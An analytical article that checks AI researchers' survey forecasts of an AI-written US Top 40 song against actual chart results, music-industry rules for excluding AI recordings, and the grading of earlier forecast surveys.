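The table sets the main candidates against the survey's conditions. The last column leaves aside how high the song placed.

| Song | Best reported US position | Words | Music and lead vocal | Composition and audio conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xania Monet, "Let Go, Let God" | No. 21, Hot Gospel Songs, 2025 | Telisha Jones | Suno | Audio met, composition in part |
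| Breaking Rust, "Walk My Walk" | No. 1, Country Digital Song Sales, November 2025 | Unknown | Apparently a generator | Probably met, but the maker hasn't explained |
| Haven, "I Run" (first version) | None, withdrawn in 2025 | Unknown | Lead vocal made with Suno | Doubtful |
| IngaRose, "Celebrate Me" | No. 1, US iTunes, April 2026 | A person, according to IngaRose's account | Suno | Audio met, composition in part |
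| Fenix Flexin, "Rubberz" | No. 58, Hot 100, August 2026 | Probably Treblo | Probably Treblo, with human ad-libs | Probably met |

By this measure, no AI-generated song has reached the US Top 40, and the closest candidate fell 18 places short. This finding is based on press coverage from August to December 2026, not on a check of every weekly chart.

Checking the Hot 100 each week wouldn't settle the question either, because the chart doesn't label songs by how they were made. "Rubberz" was on the chart for weeks before outsiders could show where it came from, and they succeeded largely because a revealing file name had survived and because a rapper singing like a British indie star invited questions. A generated song in its performer's usual style, without such a file name, might have aroused no suspicion. Brooks says artists who use these tools routinely hide it, for the same reason that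 they don't volunteer uncleared samples. An undisclosed AI-generated song may therefore have already reached the Top 40, though there is no evidence of one.

Producers who replace a generated vocal with a human one are even harder to detect, but their records would count as AI-assisted. "Rubberz" opened the more important loophole, in which an artist has a generator imitate their own voice, so nobody has grounds to complain of impersonation.

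An openly disclosed AI voice doesn't necessarily limit a song's popularity. In South Korea, a ballad written by people, with vocals generated by Suno, reached No. 1 on Melon, the country's largest music streaming platform, on 13 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026).

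## Charts outside the United States and the rules that exclude AI recordings

The ballad by Meomuru that reached No. 1 on Melon charted far higher than "Rubberz" did on the Hot 100. English-language reports translate its title as "The Adult I Dreamed Of" or "Have You Become the Adult You Dreamed of?". Meomuru is a project of Glorywave, two songwriter-producers who have spent a decade writing for Korean singers.

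Some coverage credited Suno only with the vocals, but The Korea Times' *AI music tops local chart* (2026) reports that the duo wrote the lyrics and Suno generated the melody, arrangement and vocals. The duo then refined the melody and chords and corrected the synthetic singer's unnatural Korean pronunciation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI-generated ballad conquers Melon chart* also attributes the melody to AI. If that is right, Suno wrote most of the music but not the lyrics.

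### A Korean hit without fans

Glorywave released the song on 23 June 2026 with no fan base and no television promotion. It spread as background music for short videos, and by 2 October it was No. 29 on Melon's Top 100. Two weeks later it was No. 3 there and, according to The Korea Times' *AI-assisted songs storm Korean music charts*, No. 2 on Genie Music and YouTube Music. In November it overtook several girl groups with devoted followings and held first place for more than a week.

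It then won *Inkigayo*, a weekly television chart show, on 29 November. Meomuru scored 4,997 points, ahead of ILLIT's 4,834 and Tomorrow x Together's 4,720, according to Tiền Phong's Vietnamese report *Tranh cãi ca khúc AI thắng hai nhóm nhạc nổi tiếng*. Digital listening accounted for 4,883 of its points, broadcasts for 113 and the advance vote for one. The show bases half of each score on digital listening and the rest on social media, album sales, broadcasts and audience votes. If the scale runs to 10,000, the song took nearly 98% of the points available for listening and almost none of the others.

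A great many people played Meomuru, though hardly anyone voted for it, whereas a few thousand buyers can decide the No. 1 on Country Digital Song Sales. Novelty doesn't seem to explain the song's success, because many listeners reportedly learned only afterwards that the singer was artificial. Glorywave had disclosed the AI vocals in the album description on Melon, but Melon doesn't label such songs. By mid-October, after the song had reached No. 3, the press was covering it as an AI song, so curiosity may have helped it climb the last two places.

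Meomuru is the best chart evidence so far that a generator can write and sing music at the standard of a hit. Korean ballads and American pop are different markets, but Suno probably doesn't sing better in Korean than in English, since the producers had to fix its Korean pronunciation. Another song made with Suno, "Forest of the Heart" by a creator called Joseon HipHop, had already reached No. 89 on Melon with human-written lyrics and a melody and vocals from Suno.

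The song still doesn't meet the survey item, because Melon is a single Korean streaming service and the item specifies the US Top 40. The system also didn't produce the whole song. People wrote the lyrics, which press reports credit with much of the song's appeal to listeners in their thirties and forties, and two experienced professionals edited the system's output.

### A Madonna cover and a French title on Italian radio

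In Australia, the Queensland DJ and producer Josh Fawaz had a hit in 2026 with a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" that used AI-generated vocals and drums. Mondaq puts it at No. 4 on two Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) charts. Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework* reports that it peaked at No. 2 in May on the Top 20 Australian Singles chart, where it had spent 16 weeks by late August. Both figures could be right, since they may refer to different charts or weeks. Judging by its name, the Australian Singles chart excludes foreign acts, which would make a high position easier to reach than on a chart open to everyone.

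More impressively, Legal 500's *Human Creativity Over AI-Generated Recordings* (2026) reports that the cover became the most-played song on Australian commercial radio. The listening experiments couldn't show whether people would tolerate an AI voice after dozens of plays. Station programmers were apparently satisfied that listeners tolerated this one, since they had good reason to drop a record that drove them away.

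But Fawaz's record is almost no evidence that AI can compose a hit. Madonna's song was a worldwide hit decades before any generator existed, and the software supplied only part of the performance on the new version. A cover therefore does not meet the survey's composition condition, even if it reaches No. 1 in the United States.

Italy had a similar radio success. "Dimanche Midi Pile", a track credited to Gisèle and licensed by Warner Records, rose to No. 21 on the national airplay chart in the week of 6 August 2026. All Music Italia counts 5,083 plays on 82 stations between 3 July and 12 August, or about three plays per station every two days. On 12 August FIMI, the Italian record industry association, removed the track from the main sales and streaming chart for failing its AI criteria. The RTL 102.5 radio group also dropped it. The removal doesn't show which parts of the song were made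 with software, so the song is hard to use for the capability test, except as evidence that radio programmers were happy to play it.

### The line between generated and assisted

FIMI's criteria were less than two weeks old when it applied them, but Sweden had already excluded a song in January. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece by former professional composer Steve Canfield, describes the case. The Swedish branch of IFPI, the international record industry federation, barred "Jag vet, du är inte min" by the AI artist Jacub from the official chart, Sverigetopplistan, because it was mainly AI-generated. Its makers replied that human songwriters and producers had made it through a "focused, conscious and human-driven creative process".

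On 10 July 2026, IFPI, the Recording Industry Association of America and six other organisations introduced two common labels for recordings. A track is AI-generated if AI produced all of it or a primary part, such as the lead vocal or a key instrumental performance. It is AI-assisted if people mainly made it and AI contributed a smaller element.

On 29 July a group of companies including Sony, Universal and Warner proposed chart rules that rely on the same distinction, and IFPI (2026) adopted them the next day. (Warner's own Gisèle track was off the Italian chart two weeks later.) Chart compilers must exclude a recording made with generative AI if they have "reason to believe" that it fails any of six criteria:

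- the AI service was authorised and lawful
- people made a substantial part of the recording, in IFPI's phrase "substantially human made"
- nothing suggests chart or stream manipulation
- the recording complies with the law, including copyright and rights over a person's voice or likeness
- its release doesn't breach the AI service's terms
- consumers can see that the makers used AI, where laws or industry standards require it

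IFPI immediately applied the principles to the charts it runs, which cover 28 countries in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It listed 24 more national charts that it was working to bring under the principles, including those of France, Germany and South Korea. The United States and the United Kingdom are on neither list.

Several of the criteria don't depend on how much of a song AI made. A songwriter who did most of the work could still lose a chart place because the generator lacked a licence. A Munich court ruled on 31 July that the AI music generator Suno had infringed copyright, though the decision wasn't yet final. In September Suno launched a version that it says it developed with licensed material from Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. The Korea Times' *AI music is already charting. Korea is slow to respond* reports both events and adds that Universal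 and Sony were still suing Suno. Whether a Suno song can appear on an IFPI chart may therefore depend on a licensing deal.

Australia's rule is narrower. ARIA's code of practice (2026) excludes titles for which AI generated "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements", starting with the chart dated 31 August. Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts* reports that ARIA's guidance excludes recordings with an AI lead vocal. It allows AI backing vocals under a human lead, AI mastering, stem separation and AI instrument sounds that a person plays. ARIA chose not to apply IFPI's test of whether the AI service was authorised, because licensing was still changing quickly.

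Under this rule Fawaz's cover is ineligible, and Meomuru's ballad would be too. ARIA relies heavily on what artists tell it. They answer questions about AI when they submit a release, and Legal 500 describes the answers as voluntary. ARIA can also ask record companies and streaming services for help, and can reject a title if they refuse. It based its ruling on Fawaz's cover on information from Fawaz, who had added the AI vocals and drums to the credits after the song became a hit. Artists can appeal a ruling to ARIA's chart committee and then to its board.

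EarOne, which compiles Italy's radio chart, checks more thoroughly. Under its policy of 22 September, anyone who sends a song to radio stations through its platform must declare whether AI generated it or assisted with it. EarOne compares the declaration with the result of a detector from the French company Ircam Amplify. If the two don't match, it asks the distributor to explain and makes further checks, and it removes a song only after confirming that AI generated it. Stations can still play the song, and EarOne counts those plays but leaves them out of the chart.

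### Billboard's position

Billboard has no such rule. On 25 August, the day of ARIA's announcement, it promised to identify songs on its charts that use AI, but didn't promise to exclude them. It has used Deezer's detector for this and welcomed the system its data supplier announced the same day. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) described the new tools as a way to enforce Billboard's existing rules, but those rules hadn't kept "Rubberz" off the Hot 100.

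Luminate (2026) uses a program to flag artists and songs that are likely to be AI-made, then confirms or rejects the flags by audio matching. By late August the company had identified thousands of AI items but hadn't yet made the labels visible to customers. It concentrates on heavily streamed music from 2023 onwards, which is the right place to look for hits. Luminate warns that a song without a label may still be AI, because it hasn't screened its whole database. Its "AI Generated" label is for fully AI-created tracks, so a generated song with a rapper's ad-libs might not get one.

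Ownership may explain why Billboard differs from the others. Record companies' associations run the Australian, Italian and Swedish charts, and their members have a direct interest in excluding music made with tools they accuse of copying their recordings. Billboard is a magazine, and a joint venture that includes Penske Media owns Luminate. Billboard could still adopt a similar rule later.

| Chart | What the compiler leaves out | How it checks |
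|---|---|---|
| IFPI's own charts, 28 countries | Recordings that fail any of the six criteria | Principles specify no method |
| ARIA, Australia | Recordings with an AI lead vocal or other primary part | Artists' answers, help from suppliers, appeals |
| FIMI, Italy | Recordings from unauthorised AI services or not substantially human | Unclear |
| EarOne, Italian radio | Recordings that AI wholly or mainly generated | Sender's declaration compared with a detector |
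| Melon, South Korea | Tracks made only by prompting | Review before distribution |
| Hot 100, United States | No AI exclusion as of August 2026 | Deezer's detector and Luminate's screening, for labels only |

Meomuru could be No. 1 on Melon despite the service's rule against AI music because the rule covers only songs made entirely by prompting. Glorywave had written lyrics and edited the result. When *Inkigayo*'s producers faced complaints, they said they couldn't arbitrarily leave out a song that Korean platforms had officially released.

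### The songwriting gap

Canfield objects that these rules cover the recording but not the songwriting. The labels that the industry agreed on 10 July don't apply to lyrics or composition "at this point". He argues that a performance leaves traces in the audio that a detector can find, but a chord progression or a second verse doesn't, so the industry standardised what it could check. He also points out that Apple Music had introduced a separate tag for AI composition, including lyrics, four months earlier, so the industry could have asked for that information but chose not to.

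He is right about the labels, but ARIA's guidance, published five days after his article, goes a little further. According to Mondaq's summary, a recording is AI-assisted if people wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and main instruments. This leaves it unclear how ARIA would classify a singer's recording, with a live band, of a song written entirely by a generator. The recording isn't AI-assisted by that description, and it doesn't match the examples of AI-generated recordings, which are all performances. ARIA could still decide that the writing was the "primary portion" of the creative work, but in practice the singer would have to tell ARIA that a generator wrote the song.

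The survey item, by contrast, covers both the writing and the recording. A sung recording that met both conditions would have an AI lead vocal, so it would be ineligible for the charts in Australia and, very probably, under IFPI's principles. It could hold a chart place in those countries only if it were not openly labelled as AI. A song written by AI but recorded by a human band could chart, but it would not meet the survey's audio condition.

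### What absence from a chart is worth

Without exclusion rules, a long absence of AI songs from a chart would be some evidence that the systems weren't good enough. One can put rough numbers on how much. Suppose that, if the systems are good enough, there is a chance p that one of their songs would have reached the Top 40 by now, and a chance h that nobody would find out that AI had made it. If the systems aren't good enough, assume that no AI song charts. The chance of seeing no known AI hit even though the systems are good enough is then

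$$1 - p(1-h)$$

and the absence multiplies the odds that they aren't good enough by one over that figure. Take p as 0.8, an invented value, and start from even odds.

| Situation | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the systems aren't good enough |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, nobody hides AI use | 5 | 83% |
| No rule, half of such hits go undetected | 1.7 | 63% |
| No rule, nine in ten go undetected | 1.1 | 52% |
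| Fully enforced exclusion | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, the absence of AI songs is not evidence of whether the systems could write a hit, because the chart would look the same either way. The Hot 100 belongs somewhere in the middle rows. Billboard doesn't exclude AI songs, but makers can hide their use of AI, as "Rubberz" showed.

The new rules also give musicians more reason to hide their use of AI. An artist who discloses an AI lead vocal to ARIA loses the chart place, any ARIA award and any sales certification. Spotify said in August that it would label AI personas and, by default, keep their music out of its recommendations, which would reduce a disclosed act's streams in the United States as well. Glorywave has received no songwriting royalties for its No. 1 because Korea's main copyright association hasn't registered the song. The association announced criteria for AI-assisted works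 in August but withdrew them after 22 days. Other songwriters seem to have kept quiet about using AI. South Korea's state auditors found that 29 composers had each submitted more than 200 songs to the association in 2024, and that about 5,200 of the songs showed signs of generative AI.

The available detection tools reportedly struggle when AI made only part of a track. A music industry official quoted in The Straits Times' *AI-assisted song climbs South Korean charts* said that measuring the human and AI shares can depend largely on "what the creator chooses to disclose". Once Luminate's labels are public, its screening could lower h for the most-streamed songs in the United States, and the absence of AI songs from the Hot 100 would mean more than it does now.

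The removals in Sweden and Italy are evidence that AI recordings were drawing enough listeners to affect the charts, since nobody needs to remove a song that hardly anyone plays. EarOne still counts the plays, so it could work out where an excluded song would have ranked. ARIA, however, may delete a song from past charts, so someone who looks up the Australian charts in a few years could find no sign that an AI recording had been there.

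## How large the error was and what explains it

Two gradings of the researchers' forecasts came out in the first half of 2023. Both marked the Top 40 song and the artist imitation as not yet achieved, which was fair because Suno v3 and Udio were still about a year away. The graders couldn't tell whether the song forecasts were accurate, but their results for the other tasks show how reliable the same researchers were on similar questions.

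### The gradings of 2023

In his essay *Through a Glass Darkly* (Asterisk, June 2023), Alexander compared the median date researchers gave for a 50% chance of AI doing each task with the year he thought, with help from three judges, an AI system had first done it. Of the 2016 forecasts, six were too early and six too late. The only bad miss was the video game Angry Birds, which researchers had been 90% sure AI would have mastered by then. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

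The forecasts from the summer of 2022 were much less accurate. Nine milestones had come earlier than forecast and none later. Eight of the nine had come before the date by which the researchers gave them even a 10% chance of happening. Three of them (winning at poker, sorting unfamiliar objects into classes and writing simple Python code) had happened before the survey began.

The nine-to-nothing score is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it looks. The earliest 50% date in the 2022 answers was 2024, and Alexander was writing in June 2023, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. The eight tasks that AI completed before the researchers' 10% dates are better evidence, because only about three of the 32 should have come that early if those dates had been accurate.

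His lists are also inconsistent. He counts transcribing speech and turning a video into a view from another angle as achieved when he grades the 2016 forecasts, but not when he grades those from 2022. Without those two, four of the 2016 milestones were earlier than forecast and six were later, which is still no sign of a strong bias in either direction.

Another grading, from February 2023, gave the 2016 answers a numerical score, using a standard measure called the Brier score:

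$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p is the probability the researchers gave that a task would be achieved by the grading date, o is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't, and N is the number of tasks. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who gives every task 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying all their predicted waits by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the dates at random among the tasks gave 0.31, so the researchers had some idea which tasks were easier. The grader counted ten milestones as achieved, and the forecasts implied about nine.

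The songs contributed almost nothing to this. The grader rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed, which for both songs was 10%. AI had written neither, so each added (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01, to the sum. The researchers got credit for thinking that AI probably wouldn't write a hit in the first few years, which was easy to guess.

Both gradings used only the forecasts of people who named dates. The people who gave probabilities forecast an AI-written Top 40 song in 2036, ten years later than the first group. Their forecast would have looked just as accurate in 2023, because AI had not written such a song by then.

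### The error in years

A grader at the end of 2026 can do better, because a date exists for at least one reading of the milestone. The error is

$$e = A - F$$

where A is the date the milestone arrived and F is the forecast 50% date. A negative error means that the song came sooner than forecast, so the researchers were too cautious. A positive error means that they were too optimistic.

Under the capability test, plausible arrival dates range from spring 2024 to 2026, so the table uses spring 2024 and mid-2026. No song has passed the chart test, so A is December 2026 at the earliest and each figure is a minimum. The 2022 row uses Alexander's median for the song, 2029, seven years after that survey.

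| Forecast | 50% date | Capability from spring 2024 | Capability from mid-2026 | Chart test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, averaged curves | late 2027 | −3.6 | −1.4 | −1.0 or higher |
| 2016, median of those naming dates | mid-2026 | −2.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 or higher |
| 2016, median of those giving probabilities | mid-2036 | −12.1 | −9.9 | −9.5 or higher |
| 2016, median method | late 2038 | −14.6 | −12.4 | −12.0 or higher |
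| 2019, averaged curves | start of 2028 | −3.7 | −1.5 | −1.1 or higher |
| 2019, median method | early 2031 | −6.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 or higher |
| 2022, median of those naming dates | mid-2029 | −5.2 | −3.0 | −2.6 or higher |
| 2023, averaged curves | before late 2033 | −9.5 or higher | −7.3 or higher | −6.9 or higher |

If AI could write a Top 40 song by spring 2024, every forecast in the table with a known date was too late, by two to almost fifteen years. The strict reading of "feasible" would add another year to each error.

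Whether a forecast was too cautious or too optimistic can depend on the test. The 2016 respondents who named dates gave an even chance of an AI-written Top 40 song by mid-2026. That was two years too cautious on the capability test but at least half a year too optimistic on the chart test, and the second error grows every month that no AI song charts. The headline forecast of late 2027 can't be judged on the chart test yet. If an AI song enters the Top 40 during 2027, the forecast will have been right to within a year. If none has by 2030, it will have been more than two years too optimistic.

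Each survey should be scored on the question its respondents were asked, which for AI Impacts' surveys is the capability test. The GovAI team asked in 2019 about a song that "reaches the US Top 40", so only the last column applies to its respondents. The median forecast among those who named dates was five and a half years, which ended in spring 2025. That was at least a year and a half too early. The averaged forecast from the same survey, the start of 2028, has not yet come due.

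The other half of the 2016 sample can now be scored too. Those respondents gave a 27.5% chance that the song would be feasible "within 10 years", a period that ended in mid-2026. If AI could write such a song by then, their squared error is 0.53, about twice that of someone who said 50%, and the forecast is among the worse ones in the survey. If the test is instead whether such a song reached the chart, the error is 0.08, and the forecast is among the better ones.

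None of the errors in the 2016 forecasts is large compared with the uncertainty the researchers expressed, since both 2024 and 2026 fall well inside the 10% to 90% range of those who named dates. The averaged curve in the earlier worked example gives about a 26% chance by spring 2024, and events given that chance should happen about a quarter of the time.

### Round numbers

Researchers seem to have favoured ten years as a convenient number in 2016, and five years by 2022. In Alexander's list for 2022, 16 of the 32 tasks are at exactly five years and six are at exactly ten. Adamczewski found the same preference for convenient numbers in the 2023 data, where the median answers for machines that can do every human task were 5, 20 and 50 years.

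Rounding is enough to explain the 2016 survey's error, the smaller of the two. Spring 2024 was 7.9 years after that survey, and anyone who thought "about eight years" would naturally have typed 10. But rounding pushes answers both up and down, so it can't make a whole group too cautious. It also doesn't explain the larger error in the 2022 forecast, because the song's median that year was seven years, one of only ten medians that weren't five or ten.

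Rounding matters more for how much credit the 2016 group deserves. If a third or more of the tasks get the same forecast, some of those forecasts will be right regardless of what the respondents know.

### What the researchers thought they were dating

If the 2016 respondents took the question to be about an actual chart entry, their late-2027 date might still come true.

The 2016 and 2019 results give some support to this, because the averaged date barely changed even though the GovAI team used stricter wording. The two groups may have had the same event in mind, though growing optimism or chance could also explain the similar dates.

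The forecasts for imitating an artist provide another check, because that task requires only that listeners can't tell two songs apart. If researchers were adding time for the music business, they should have put the Top 40 song later than the imitation. They did, by seven months in the 2016 aggregate and two years in the 2022 medians (2029 against 2027). But they might have forecast the same order without considering the music business, if they thought inventing a hit was harder than copying Taylor Swift.

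The same confusion may explain part of the gap between the forecasts for automating all tasks and all occupations. That gap persisted in the December 2024 survey. Portfolio's Hungarian report on the survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, and says the survey team still can't explain the difference.

Misreading the question therefore plausibly explains part of the error, but how much is unknown. AI Impacts could find out fairly easily by giving half of its next respondents the 2019 wording and half the original.

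### Who answered

The sample may not have included the people who know most about generating music. AI Impacts recruits authors from general machine learning venues, which in 2023 were NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. The list doesn't include ISMIR, the main conference on computing and music, or ICASSP, where much audio research appears. Alexander makes a similar point about the human-level questions, arguing that many respondents work on computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered the subject.

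If this were the main cause, the researchers should have done better on subjects closer to their own work, but they didn't. ChatGPT came out three months after the 2022 survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. Language models were central to machine learning in 2022, and plenty of NeurIPS and ICML authors worked on them, but this expertise evidently didn't make the forecasts about language accurate. More audio specialists might still have improved the song forecast.

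According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, because their employers now publish less at the venues where the team recruits. Companies also built the relevant song generators, and someone working on an unreleased model would have known more about 2024 than an outsider.

Other distortions in the sample should push the opposite way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about their field. Their optimism would have made the song forecast too early, but the forecast was too late when judged by the capability test.

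### Waits that didn't shrink

A forecaster who learns from events should become more accurate as the predicted event gets closer. The table compares the median wait predicted by people who named dates with the time that remained until spring 2024.

| Survey | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 years | 7.9 years | 1.3 |
| 2019 (song on the chart) | 5.5 years | 4.5 years | 1.2 |
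| 2022 | 7 years | 1.8 years | 3.9 |

The 2022 group's error was much larger, even though it made its forecast much closer to the event. It also had more evidence, because OpenAI had released Jukebox, which could produce crude singing, in 2020. Even if the capability arrived only in mid-2026, the wait the group forecast was almost twice as long as the actual wait.

To explain the general pattern, Alexander suggests that researchers choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a task that seems hard but possible. That number sounds equally reasonable in 2016 and in 2022. If AI then does the task in 2023, the 2016 forecasters look prescient and the 2022 forecasters look foolish, although both gave much the same answer.

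He tested this by checking how far the forecast date for each task moved in the six years between the two surveys. The median shift was three years, halfway between zero, if the date had stayed the same, and six, if the wait had stayed the same. The date for the Top 40 song also moved three years, from 2026 to 2029, and the date for the artist imitation moved one year.

Only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so "slow updating" isn't quite the right name for this. It was mostly a new group of people making a similar guess from a later starting point.

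Researchers can change their forecasts quickly when something gets their attention. Their forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between the two. Portfolio reports that it had moved another five years earlier by December 2024. The song forecast moved by little more than a year between 2022 and 2023, when no music generator had yet had an effect on the public like ChatGPT's. The December 2024 survey was the first that AI Impacts ran after the release of Suno v3 and Udio, so if this explanation is right, its song forecast should have moved much more.

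### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI but, as far as anyone knows, have no unusual skill in forecasting. As signs of this, they cite the effect of question wording and the wide disagreement between respondents, which means most of them must be wrong. They also give an extreme example from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked the question.

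Alexander measured the correlation between the order in which the 2022 researchers expected AI to achieve the survey's tasks and the order in which it did. He got between 0.1 and 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The researchers expected AI to achieve Angry Birds first, but it had still not done so. In the February 2023 grading, the 2016 forecasts did clearly better than a random shuffle, so the earlier group either had a better sense of the order or was luckier.

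Skilled forecasters might have done better at predicting the song, but their advantage over a simple statistical rule was smaller on AI questions than on questions overall. Alexander looked at Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions and gives more weight to those with good records. Its forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points, on the scoring scale he quotes, across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, and by 0.88 points on the 56 that concerned AI.

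A more recent comparison suggests that experts and skilled forecasters make similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in prediction contests, that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. They forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best system stood at an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 18 minutes short of the expert median with more than seven months of the year left.

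The superforecasters were no more alert to this than the experts. More forecasting practice therefore probably would not have helped the researchers date the song better, particularly when they had less than half a minute for each task in the survey.

### A sudden improvement

A researcher who extrapolated from the progress between Jukebox and late 2023 would have expected slower improvement than Suno v3 and Udio brought a few months later.

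This is a good excuse for the 2022 and 2023 groups, who had only just missed the evidence. But text and image generators had already improved just as abruptly, so by October 2023 a researcher had some reason to expect music to follow. Some outsiders had drawn the general lesson earlier. When Metaculus forecasts for human-level AI shifted to much earlier dates in the spring of 2022, one user explained that Google could now turn its money into better models almost automatically, without waiting for new ideas.

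The 2023 respondents may have reasoned this way about the song imitating an artist, since they gave it at least an even chance by 2028. Their date for the Top 40 song isn't known precisely enough to tell whether they reasoned the same way about that one.

The jump can't explain the 2016 error. Nobody in 2016 was extrapolating from Jukebox, and steady progress toward a usable generator in 2026 would have fit the ten-year guess well. The jump brought the date forward by a couple of years at the end.

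### The school essay and the bestselling novel

The surveys included two other pieces of creative work, a high school history essay and a novel good enough to be a New York Times bestseller. These are the medians from Alexander's lists.

| Task | 2016 answer | 2022 answer | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2 years later |
| Song indistinguishable from a Taylor Swift song | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year later |
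| Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | 3 years later |
| Bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 | 14 years earlier |

On the capability test, the result for the essay was similar to that for the song. Alexander judged that AI achieved it in 2023, the year the 2016 group had forecast and two years before the 2022 group's forecast, even though most of the 2022 group answered only a few months before ChatGPT came out. The other grader had marked it as unmet in February 2023 because there was no documented case of an AI essay earning high marks, so the arrival date is disputed even for this fairly plain milestone.

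Researchers' forecast for the novel changed the most. In 2016 they expected it twenty years after the song, and in 2022 only three years after. If they had thought that the methods behind language models would work for music, their forecast for the song should have moved earlier too. It moved later instead, which fits the idea that researchers revise a forecast when they have seen AI do something similar, and otherwise give a typical number of years.

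Anyone who scores the forecast for the novel will have to choose between quality and sales, as with the song.

### Forecasters with exact questions

Some forecasts about AI music leave much less room for argument. *No fully AI-generated song will reach #1 on the Billboard Hot 100*, published on a personal website, gives a 75% probability that no such song will top the chart by 31 December 2026. To count, a song's voice, words and music must all come from AI, and the artist, the label or credible press reports must confirm it. A song with human lyrics doesn't count, nor does one whose makers never disclosed the use of AI.

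That forecast looks right, because no known AI song has charted higher than No. 58. It gave 75% to the correct outcome, so its squared error is 0.06. It is one person's opinion about one year, so it proves little about forecasting ability. The forecaster was right that the industry's habits would hold AI songs back, but also argued that AI voices still often sounded robotic, which doesn't fit well with the blind listening tests.

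Exact rules can also make a forecast's question slightly different from the one people care about. If an artist had secretly used a generator and gone to No. 1, this forecast would still have counted as correct. "Rubberz" would probably have failed the rules even at the top of the chart, given the human ad-libs and the rapper's account of how he made it. The AI Impacts wording is vague about the judge, but under it the system would get credit for such a song.

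Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a larger set of precise forecasts. These came from a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people to predict where various measures would stand at the end of 2025. About three-quarters had worked in or studied AI, mostly for five years or less, and half expected that machines would be able to do every human task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
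|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
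| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too low on two others, by 13 and 20 percentage points, and too high on the fifth. People who expected human-level machines soon did no better than the rest. This record doesn't fit the claim that everyone underestimates AI. These forecasters also had advantages that people forecasting an AI-written Top 40 song lacked, including a one-year horizon, a number to predict and a recent score to start from.

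The forecasters did worse on outcomes outside the laboratory. They predicted about half the actual revenue and expected public concern to grow much more than it did. One forecast was too low and the other too high, so they don't show a general bias. Epoch AI partly attributes the weaker results to a shortage of good data to extrapolate from.

The Top 40 milestone combines both kinds of question. Whether a generator can write a song of a given quality is like a question about a test score, although no such score exists for hit songs. Whether the public takes up the song is more like a question about revenue or public concern. The Second Thoughts essay on AI milestones observed in 2023 that progress on tidy, artificial problems such as chess and the bar exam had often beaten expectations, while self-driving cars had kept falling behind them. So far, the audio has arrived ahead of most forecasts,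 while the chart entry has lagged behind some of them.

### How much one song can prove

Suppose that someone wants to know whether AI researchers are generally too cautious about generative media. If they have no bias, each milestone has a 50% chance of arriving before its 50% date. Suppose that, if they are too cautious, the chance is 80%. A single early arrival then multiplies the odds that they are too cautious by

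$$\frac{0.8}{0.5} = 1.6$$

Someone who began undecided would move from 50% to 62%, and it would take seven early arrivals in a row to make the odds better than 20 to 1. On the chart test, once the forecast date has passed without a hit, the same calculation gives 0.2 divided by 0.5, and the undecided person would move to 29%. The song is weak evidence on either test, and the direction in which it moves the person depends on which test they choose.

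More milestones would help only if they were independent, and they often aren't. ChatGPT met five of them at once, so those five early arrivals reflect one event that researchers failed to foresee. The Top 40 song and the artist imitation are just as closely tied, since the same generators would meet both. Only about six of the 32 tasks involve producing text, sound or images for people to enjoy or use: the two songs, the essay, the novel, reading text aloud and the video from a new angle. Those six may depend on only three or four separate developments.

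Second Thoughts sensibly suggests treating the first few AI discoveries as possible flukes and becoming confident only after several in different fields. The same rule works for forecasting errors. The song's arrival before its forecast date would mean more if researchers had also forecast video, speech and fiction milestones too late, and if those errors involved different forecasters and AI systems.

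Part of that test is now possible. Half of the 2016 respondents estimated the probability that each of the 32 tasks would be feasible within ten years. AI Impacts has published the medians, and the ten years have passed. A panel of judges could mark each task as met or unmet and score all 32 medians, including the one for the song.
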